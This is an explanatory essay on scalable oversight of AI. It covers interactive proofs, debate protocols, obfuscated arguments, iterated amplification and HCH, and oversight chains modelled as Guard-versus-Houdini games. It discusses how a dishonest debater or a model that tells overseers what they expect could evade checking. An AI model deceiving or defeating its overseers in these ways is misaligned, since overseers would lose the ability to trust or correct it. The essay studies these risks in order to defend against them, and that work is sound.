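An interactive proof lets a verifier question a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in 1985. The prover may use unlimited computation, while the verifier has to work in polynomial time but can toss coins and ask questions that the prover can't predict. Hammond and Adam-Day (*Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2024) require such a system to be complete and sound, with a limited probability of error for each.

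The secret coin-toss test for whether two networks differ is an interactive proof. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE and no others, a result known as IP = PSPACE. This is why a polynomial-time verifier can confirm a forced win at Hex by questioning a powerful prover. If the prover could send only one message and the verifier couldn't toss coins, they could settle only the questions in NP.

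### A sum-check worked by hand

Shamir's proof builds on the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a formula over every combination of 0 and 1 inputs. For the formula

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 2*xy*

the four combinations give 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the total is 6. The verifier could add these four numbers without help, but a formula with 60 variables has more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

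Both sides do the arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 6.
2. The prover adds up the formula over both values of *y*, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 4*x* + 1.
3. The verifier checks that the values of 4*x* + 1 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 6, which they do (1 + 5). It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say *x* = 7, and calculates that 4*x* + 1 is 29.
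4. The prover puts *x* = 7 into the original formula and sends the result, 15*y* + 7.
5. The verifier checks that the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 29, which they do (7 + 22). It picks another random number, say *y* = 3, and gets 52.
6. The verifier calculates *g*(7, 3) = 7 + 3 + 42 = 52 from the original formula. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. It can't send 4*x* + 1, whose two values add up to 6, so it has to send a different line, such as 5*x* + 1. Two different lines modulo 101 agree at most at one value of *x*, and these agree only at *x* = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on and its false total will pass. If the verifier picks 7, the false line gives 36 where the true one gives 29, and the prover has to defend 36 with a second false line, such as 22*y* + 7. At *y* = 3 that line gives 73,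 but the verifier's own calculation gives 52.

In each round, at most one of the 101 possible numbers is lucky for the prover, so a false total passes at most about 2 per cent of the time. A larger prime reduces that chance. With a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ and a formula with 60 variables, none of them raised to a power, a false total passes less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. The verifier needs 60 rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

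The protocol works only if the verifier can evaluate the formula at inputs such as *x* = 7, even though only 0 and 1 mean anything in the original question. Human judgment provides no such formula. A lawyer can say whether a contract is sound with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but giving the clause the value 7 makes no sense. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that consult a "black box", a source whose answers the verifier can see but whose workings it can't. The paper adds that efficient checking is still possible in this case if two provers compete.

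### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using such a competition to train AI systems. The game goes as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping its opponent.

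Developers would reward the systems for winning debates, hoping that honest arguments would win. After training, developers could use the systems' answers without holding a debate each time.

One example in the paper is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each of these statements and been wrong. The debate should end when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. Nobody has to compare every destination, because if one is better than Alice's, Bob can win by naming it.

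Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

*AI Safety via Debate* analyzes debates before a polynomial-time judge. A judge alone can settle the questions in P, and a judge who checks one system's evidence can settle those in NP. If an opponent may reply once, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE.

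Hex shows why. If two systems disagree about whether the player to move can force a win, they can play the game from that position, with the system that says "yes" moving first. That system can guarantee a win if a winning strategy exists, and otherwise its opponent can always stop it. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see which one connected its two sides.

The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly, which may take exponentially more computation than the judge has, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical learning methods to reach all of PSPACE.

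### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A disputed sum shows how the judge can settle a debate with little work. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,300, when the true total is 50,000. She has to give a subtotal for each half, and says 25,100 and 25,200. Because these add up to her false total, at least one must be wrong. Bob knows that the second half adds up to 24,900 and points to it. Alice then has to split those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and give subtotals that add up to 25,200, and so on. After ten halvings, one number remains, and the judge looks it up and sees that Alice has misstated it.

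If Alice's total is right and she gives true subtotals, Bob cannot point to a false one, and the last number will match her claim. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number. A million numbers would take only 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a large number, where the judge finishes by checking whether a single number is prime.

Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewing system disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the company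 runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

The judge can read even less under a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out her whole calculation at the start and Bob names one step he considers wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a calculation made of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob disputes, one for the result Alice gave, and two for the inputs to that step. They also prove that for every question debate can efficiently settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge has to read at least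 about log₂ *n* bits, so there is little room to reduce the reading further.

These theorems measure how much the judge reads, which is different from how long a person needs to understand it. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the disputed sum, Bob does far more work than the judge because he has to know the true subtotals. If only one number were wrong and he had to guess which half contained it at each step, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

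### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from either four or six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was never shown the whole image. Two players had access to the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge then chose between the two digits. In a variant, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

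| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, which could have exaggerated the benefit of debate. To avoid this, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, with the liar committed to that lie in advance, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The commitment matters because pixels that suggest a 3 may not also suggest an 8, so a liar who can switch between them has more ways to win.

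The liar succeeded mostly on a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. The honest player could have refuted the first lie by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one, but the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. How easy a lie is to refute therefore depends partly on what evidence the debaters can show.

The judge in this experiment lacked information, and could have recognised most of the digits if it had seen the whole image. Irving and colleagues had no systems that reasoned better than people, so they gave the players more information than the judge instead. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and before each move they searched through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge. The experiment shows that an opponent can help a judge who is missing facts, but not that an opponent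 can help a judge who couldn't follow the argument even with all the facts.

### Doubts about judges and debaters

Irving and colleagues list several ways debate could fail with people as judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge may accept a lie that fits their beliefs even after a good rebuttal. Possible remedies include taking a majority vote of judges, training them, and giving more weight to those who have done well on tests.

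A debate may also end at a statement full of terms the judge doesn't know, but Irving and colleagues argue that the judge can sometimes still check it. In their example, one system disputes a step in a long mathematical proof. Both systems accept that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can see that the object must then be unique without knowing what either term means. A system that disputes the proof has to name the proof's first mistake at the start, so it cannot accept the premises and then reject them one at a time. The paper acknowledges that this may leave readers uneasy, since nobody had shown that people can reliably judge such steps.

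The two debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Developers can arrange this by using two copies of the same model, but the copies are likely to share errors, and neither will challenge an error that both make.

Training could also go in circles. If both systems learn to be honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and could then lose to a version that starts lying again. Training against earlier versions of the opponent may prevent this, though Irving and colleagues say there is no guarantee.

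### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a more serious problem in 2020 when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes that neither debater knows, and Alice claims that the number is itself prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob runs a fast primality test and knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. To find a factor, he would have to choose the half that contains it about 3,300 times in a row, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses,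 he will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, the judge will confirm this, and Alice will win.

Alice set this problem with almost no effort, and Bob can't solve it. An opponent with unlimited computing power would find the factor, so the PSPACE theorem still holds. But for debaters with realistic limits, lying in this case is easier than refuting the lie.

A judge could avoid being fooled in this case, because Bob can use the primality test to make a short argument of his own. The debates Barnes and Christiano studied were harder to settle. They were about physics problems, and the judges lacked the debaters' expertise. Dishonest arguments didn't look obviously different from honest ones, since both could be long and depend on every step.

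Bob then tells the judge that Alice's argument must contain an error somewhere, although he can't point to it. He can say this honestly about a flawed argument or dishonestly about a sound one, and the judge hears the same complaint either way. Checking a few steps at random hardly helps, because it will usually miss a single error in a long argument. A judge who always believes Alice will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who always believes Bob will reject long honest ones. The same problem affects amplification, which also splits questions into parts.

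### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument. This is the approach that Brown-Cohen and colleagues took in 2024 in doubly-efficient debate, so called because both the honest debater and the judge have to work efficiently. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including each point at which she relied on a human judgment.
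2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgment.

According to the theorem, if it takes *T* steps to work out the answer, an honest debater can win in a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments the judge needs stays constant as *T* grows. If Alice has made a mistake, Bob can find it by going through her steps one by one, which takes about as long as it took her to write them. Her trick with the prime factors no longer works, because she would have to write out a check for every possible factor.

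One of the paper's examples is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but lawyers can't read every draft in full during training. With this kind of debate, a person would read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgment as random. Suppose a researcher asking whether caffeine helps students learn needs to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might estimate that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her estimate. If he doesn't, the debaters draw the answer at random, using her estimate as the probability. Each contributes a random number and the fractional part of the sum decides the answer,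 so neither can choose a convenient result. This solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018, which was that a dishonest system could choose outcomes over many random steps that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

This version also requires that small errors in the estimates have only a limited effect on the final answer. If every estimate is off by at most *δ*, the probability of a final "yes" must change by at most *K* times *δ*, for some number *K*. Averaging many people's opinions meets this condition with a small *K*, but checking whether an odd number of them said "yes" does not, because one changed opinion reverses the answer.

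The number of human judgments is then proportional to *K*², and a constant number can still be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million sampled judgments to settle one disputed step (taking natural logarithms), and the correct side is guaranteed to win only 60 per cent of the time before any repetition. Nothing suggests that a practical version would need so many, but the theorem only describes how the number of judgments grows and doesn't show that collecting them is feasible.

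A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check in full given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible even when the AI system's calculation is short, because the version people can judge may have far more steps. For a computer program, the coding system would have to document how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This requirement removes the main advantage of the 2018 proposal, in which a short debate could replace an argument too large to write down.

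The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments and that those judgments are correct, at least on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people are systematically wrong about some questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different answer to obfuscation in 2025. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find Alice's mistake. He only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. Each round goes as follows:

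1. Alice, the prover, says whether the probability that Bob, the estimator, has already given for the disputed claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These estimates imply a new probability for the disputed claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains on average in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
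5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the disputed claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, all of which must be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob says that the whole argument is certainly wrong and that each subclaim is 75 per cent likely to be true. These statements are consistent because any of the four could be the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says that 75 per cent is too low. If a person checks it, she gains 0.25 with a probability of 75 per cent and loses 0.75 with a probability of 25 per cent, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

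Bob therefore needs estimates in which Alice can't find a pattern of errors. The proof constructs them by playing Alice's strategy against itself many times and adjusting the estimates whenever that strategy can distinguish them from the truth. This takes somewhat more computation than Alice uses, and the amount depends heavily on the number of subclaims, *q*. One factor in the bound is *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is about 16,000 for four subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

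Bob could also try to defeat a true argument by giving false estimates. If he says that a true claim is unlikely, he has to estimate its subclaims in the next round. If those estimates imply that the claim is true after all, Alice gains from the contradiction. If he instead underestimates at least one subclaim, Alice chooses that one and continues. Eventually he has to tell the truth or face a human judgment that contradicts him. The possible gains increase each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses.

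This works only if a large error about the main claim requires a fairly large error about at least one subclaim. The paper calls this condition stability and measures it by a number *ρ*. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*. Suppose the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is much less stable. If exactly one step fails each time, the conclusion is always wrong even though each step may have only a 0.1 per cent chance of error, so *ρ* is 1,000.

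The harm from instability grows quickly with the number of rounds. An honest prover's guaranteed average gain is 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels into which the argument divides. With ten levels, this is 1/2,048 if *ρ* is 2 but only about one in 4.2 million if *ρ* is 4. Bob has to make estimates accurate enough to detect such small gains, which takes more computation as the gain shrinks.

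Stability affects completeness but not soundness. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, Bob can defeat her with low estimates, and the judge will reject a correct answer. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. The protocol rejects some good answers to keep out bad ones, like Leike's rule of discarding work that people can't evaluate. For a computer program, Alice would need to supply enough tests that Bob's doubts about any one of them don't matter much.

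We do not yet know how many important claims have stable arguments. A conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is a good candidate, but the judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces are independent. An argument based on ten studies would look much more stable than it is if all ten relied on the same faulty data set.

The guarantee is also an average over the training questions. At best, the theorem guarantees that a trained prover answers all but a small fraction of them correctly, so a prover that lied about one question in a million could meet that standard. Bob also needs access to a system with Alice's abilities, so the proof doesn't cover a weak estimator facing a much stronger prover.

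The theorem's history shows how hard such arguments are to check. An earlier preprint had an error in its main result because it defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given the others. Three researchers found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. They joined as co-authors for the version dated July 2026.

### Experiments with language models

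Several experiments with language models have, like the digit experiment, given the debaters information that the judge lacks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two, by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), as evidence that debate can help supervise capable AI systems. The debaters had a long article and used short quotations from it to try to convince a judge of the answer to a question, with one side arguing for a wrong answer. Some debaters were people and others were language models. The quotations served the same purpose as the revealed pixels, since a liar could select a misleading passage but had to take it from the article.

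A judge who lacks ability is harder to help, because more text doesn't supply the missing skill. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested this case. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, their tasks went beyond question answering, and in some the debaters had more computational power than the judge instead of more information. Judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong, but debate offered relatively little benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

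For oversight, the comparison with the unaided judge matters more than the comparison with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy shows that an advocate misleads the judge less when it has an opponent. But if judges are nearly as accurate with no advocates at all, debate has added little to what they could already verify. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the benefit was small partly because they hadn't trained their models to debate.

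Arnesen and colleagues (2024) did train their debaters. Hammond and Adam-Day report that training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate, whereas training a consultant to persuade did not. The trained debaters also argued better, as measured by their use of quotations. This supports Kenton and colleagues' explanation, but only for question answering about a text that the judge couldn't see. It doesn't establish that training debaters would help a judge who has all the facts but can't reason well enough to use them.

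Experiments of this kind are also unlikely to reveal obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater who has read the article can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates where the judges lacked expertise and the full argument was too long to check step by step. A stronger test would use questions that lead to such debates, have debaters try hard to hide their errors, and measure how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. Average accuracy can improve while the judge still accepts many wrong answers. Even when the judge saw six pixels and the liar had to commit to one digit, the liar won on 11 per cent of the images.

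## Amplification: building a stronger verifier from weaker parts

Amplification makes the overseer more capable, whereas debate leaves the judge as weak as before and relies on an opponent to point out faults. In amplification, a person works on a question with many copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new model on the group's answers, and copies of that model then help the person with harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task or judge the result well enough to train a model.

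### The loop

Christiano and colleagues call the method iterated amplification. It repeats these steps:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Separate copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new model to give the group's answer directly, without splitting the question.
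5. The new model replaces the old one.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into ones the model has learned to answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions too.

In one of the paper's examples, the person compares two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which design costs less, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Someone still has to decide how much a cheaper system matters compared with a more reliable one, and there is no answer key for that. The model is supposed to learn such value judgments from how the person combines the answers.

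In each round, the overseer is a person working with several copies of a model, and the model in training learns to imitate the whole group. If the group does better than one copy alone, it is stronger than the model it trains, even though none of its members is. This strength comes mainly from more computation, which the person organises by splitting the question. The group doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that a 10 per cent improvement over a single copy would be enough for the model to learn something.

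Amplification answers the regress argument by building each verifier from parts that earlier rounds have produced. The first overseer is a person. If a model is trustworthy, a person working with copies of it should be a trustworthy overseer, and if training preserves this, the next model will be trustworthy too. The chain of verifiers leads back to the person instead of continuing without end. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the method ensures alignment because everything the stronger system does originates in human supervision. But this conclusion requires that, in every round, the model is trustworthy and training preserves that trustworthiness.

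### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems with exact answers. One concerns a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to a new position. The model must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find its position after 40 applications, the overseer asks where it is after 20, and then where an item starting there would be after 20 more.

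The overseer can look up a single application of the rule, so it can work out two or three without help. Once the model has learned those, the group can handle 4 to 7 applications, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. Splitting a question about 63 applications all the way down would take 63 lookups. Training avoids this because each round splits a question only once and the current model answers the smaller questions.

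The other tasks were finding the shortest path through a network, working out a variable from a list of assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the label of the group that a point belongs to. A program written by the researchers split the questions in place of a person. To reduce the number of times they had to run it, they trained a second model to imitate it. Four processes ran in parallel:

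- The splitting program and the current model answered some questions, and the researchers recorded every decision the program made.
- The second model learned to predict those decisions.
- The second model and the current model answered many more questions together.
- The current model learned to give the resulting answers directly.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than ordinary training on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed far fewer examples. It learned to split questions using 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

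These results show that the loop can work when questions are split correctly. The researchers' program had a valid way to split every question, and its simplest questions, such as a single lookup, always received correct answers. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion came up reasonably often. In a real application, designers would have to anticipate what people might ask. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also didn't include a model that was trying to mislead its overseer.

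### HCH and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification approximates an ideal called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one account of what a good answer is, namely the answer a person would give if they could ask copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies could ask further copies, and so on.

HCH is a definition that nobody could carry out, because it requires unlimited copies of a person, each of whom waits for the copies below to finish. Iterated amplification is a training procedure that imitates a finite part of this tree of copies. If each question is split into three subquestions, ten levels of splitting correspond to a tree of 88,573 people, but each training example needs only one person and a few calls to the current model.

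HCH provides a standard for questions that have no answer key, but an answer can meet the standard and still be false. Suppose each person in the tree has an hour to work and none has studied physics. Nobody knows how capable such a tree would be. If it were large enough, it might work out a hard result in physics, or it might fail because no single person ever learns enough to ask the right subquestions.

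Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits up the evaluation instead of the answer. In the transit example, one AI system would draw up a design, and earlier systems would estimate its cost, capacity and delays. A person would use these estimates to score the design, and developers would train the system to get high scores. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups the two methods because both break hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise. Christiano and colleagues also expected many applications of amplification to train the model on a learned reward instead of having it imitate the group.

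The choice between imitation and reward affects the prover-verifier gap. A model that imitates the group mostly gives answers the group could have reached. A model rewarded for satisfying the group may find a good design that no one in the group could have drawn up, but it may also find one with a flaw that the whole group overlooks. Recursive reward modelling therefore depends on evaluation being easier than production, whereas imitation needs only a group that can answer the question.

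### Splitting questions among people

Christiano and colleagues expect people to be able to split tasks mainly because organisations often achieve more than individuals. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, since the copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another when a task doesn't divide into parallel parts. The person doing the splitting also doesn't need to read everything, because they can split a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document into questions about its parts, and continue until each question depends on a few isolated facts.

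Some questions may not divide into parts that can be answered separately. A mathematician may need years of study before she can see why a proof works, and a hundred people who each study one page may never see it. Some work divides well, as on an assembly line, but amplification requires that the particular questions overseers have to answer also divide well.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested part of this assumption with people. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. In a baseline where the claim was not broken down, judgments of whether it was true were no better than chance. Breaking the argument down by one or two levels gave more accurate judgments than the baseline across a range of settings.

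So people could sometimes recognise a bad step in isolation. But the arguments were short and broken down no more than two levels, and Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods. The experiment also tested whether people can judge the parts of an argument someone else has divided, which is easier than dividing a hard question themselves.

Ought also tried a relay in which people took ten-minute turns on a programming problem and passed on what they had learned. The results were discouraging. A defender of amplification had predicted this, because explaining a hard problem to the next person can take most of the ten minutes. The defender was more hopeful about half-hour turns and thought the participants could have done much better by agreeing on a procedure in advance.

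For tasks that don't divide easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise instead, with each expert only ruling out answers. For example, a heart specialist who can't name a patient's illness may still know that it isn't heart disease. If other specialists rule out their own fields, the remaining answer is probably right, even though none of them could have confirmed it alone. This works only when there is a list of possible answers to eliminate, and there is no such list for a plan or a program.

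According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), scalable oversight methods have made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using them in production.

### How errors accumulate

Splitting a question creates more places to make a mistake. A tree that splits each question into three subquestions, four levels deep, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. If each node independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error, the chance of no error anywhere is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30 per cent.

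Asking three copies at every node and taking the majority answer helps a great deal if the copies err independently. It helps much less if half of the errors are ones that all three copies make:

| Levels of splitting | Nodes | No error, one copy per node | No error, majority of three independent copies | No error, majority of three when half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 98% |
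| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 98.8% | 82% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 96.5% | 54% |

An error somewhere in the tree doesn't always make the final answer wrong. If one transit design costs twice as much as another, a small mistake in the estimated cost of a bus depot won't change which design is better. But when every step of an argument matters, a single error can make the answer wrong, and finding it in a long argument can be too hard for any member of the group. Obfuscated arguments cause the same problem in debate.

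The person can also reduce errors by asking questions whose answers can be checked against one another. In the 2018 shortest-path task, the splitting program queried the model for the first point on the path from one place to another. It then queried the model again or picked a random neighbour of the starting point to get a second candidate. If both candidates were next to the starting point, the program queried the model for their distances to the destination and kept the closer one. When the answers contradicted each other, the program could return a question mark instead of a guess. The random neighbour was useful because it was sometimes better than any point the model would have produced.

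Redundancy doesn't help when nobody asks a necessary subquestion. If the person comparing transit designs never asks about flooding, every copy may answer correctly and the group may still choose a system that floods. Voting also doesn't protect against copies that all deliberately give the same misleading answer.

Training adds errors of its own. Christiano and colleagues found that the trained model was always less accurate than the group it imitated. The group was also slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than the model was on the level below, because each of the group's answers depended on several right answers from the model. The method still worked on the toy tasks, where the model kept practising the easier questions until it got nearly all of them right. On real questions without an answer key, developers couldn't easily measure how much accuracy each round lost.

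### What training keeps and what the overseer can see

The group's answer comes with a record of subquestions and subanswers that someone could inspect, while the trained model gives only the final answer. Christiano and colleagues note that training discards how the task was split and that the model may solve it in a completely different way. This makes the model faster and more flexible, but it also removes the record, which served as something like a certificate for the answer.

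Two models could therefore match the group equally well in training for different reasons. One might have learned to answer as honestly as the group does, while the other might have learned to give whatever answer the overseer expects and could behave differently on questions the overseer can't check. So developers can't conclude that training has preserved the group's honesty just because the new model gives the group's answers. A модel's flaws can also do more harm when it is given more difficult work. A spam filter that slightly misunderstands what its user wants is a nuisance, but a system managing a company's security with the same misunderstanding could do serious damage.

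The overseer may also lack access to what the model knows. A model trained on millions of medical records might predict that a drug is dangerous, based on a pattern it can't break down into reasons. The person can ask about the drug's chemistry, trials and known side effects, and the group may still conclude that the drug is safe. If the model learns only to imitate this conclusion, its better knowledge goes unused.

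This matters because Christiano wants aligned assistants to be competitive with unaligned alternatives, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorses as a reasonable account of his views. Developers who train directly for results could use the pattern in the medical records without understanding it. They will have a reason to abandon amplification unless it lets the overseer use the same knowledge.

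### Does recursion multiply the faults of delegation?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his doubts about delegation to HCH, which he writes "adds recursion to the universal pernicious difficulties of delegation". In HCH, a person who can't tell whether an assistant has done good work depends on an assistant who can't tell whether its own assistants have. If each act of delegation preserves 95 per cent of what the person wanted, four levels preserve about 81 per cent and ten preserve about 60 per cent.

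He compares HCH to a large bureaucracy and expects both to be dysfunctional. A commenter replies that large organisations often do better than small ones despite obvious faults, and that human bureaucracies are very different from AI ones. Office workers have careers to protect and may not care about the organisation's purpose. In amplification, one model fills every position, so developers can put much effort into a good procedure and reuse it throughout the tree.

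But Wentworth argues that a large tree can favour persuasive answers over true ones even if everyone in it shares the same goals and means well. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a false but compelling argument that whoever reads it will repeat. A tree of 88,573 people would contain about nine such answers, and each could reach the top. Asking several copies the same question doesn't necessarily help, because the person reading the replies may find the false one the most convincing.

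The same commenter offers another defence of delegating to AI. Suppose people have systems twice as smart as themselves and need to align systems four times as smart. If the existing systems are aligned, people will do better with their help. If they aren't, people have already failed, and more research on their own is unlikely to change much. This is a good reason to use aligned assistants, but it doesn't show that a chain of them will succeed. It also doesn't cover systems that mean well but do careless work on questions nobody can check. People might trust such systems for too long.

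### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it.

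Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players use. With a Guard rated *G* and a Houdini rated *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a player who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11. A model has separate scores for playing Guard and playing Houdini, and both depend on its general ability, which the researchers measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and stops rising once the model plays as well as anyone can.

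More steps make each game easier for the Guard, but the Guard has to win all of them. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game, and that one point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Engels and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Steps in the chain | Houdini's advantage in each game | Guard's chance of winning each game | Chance of winning every game |
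|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |

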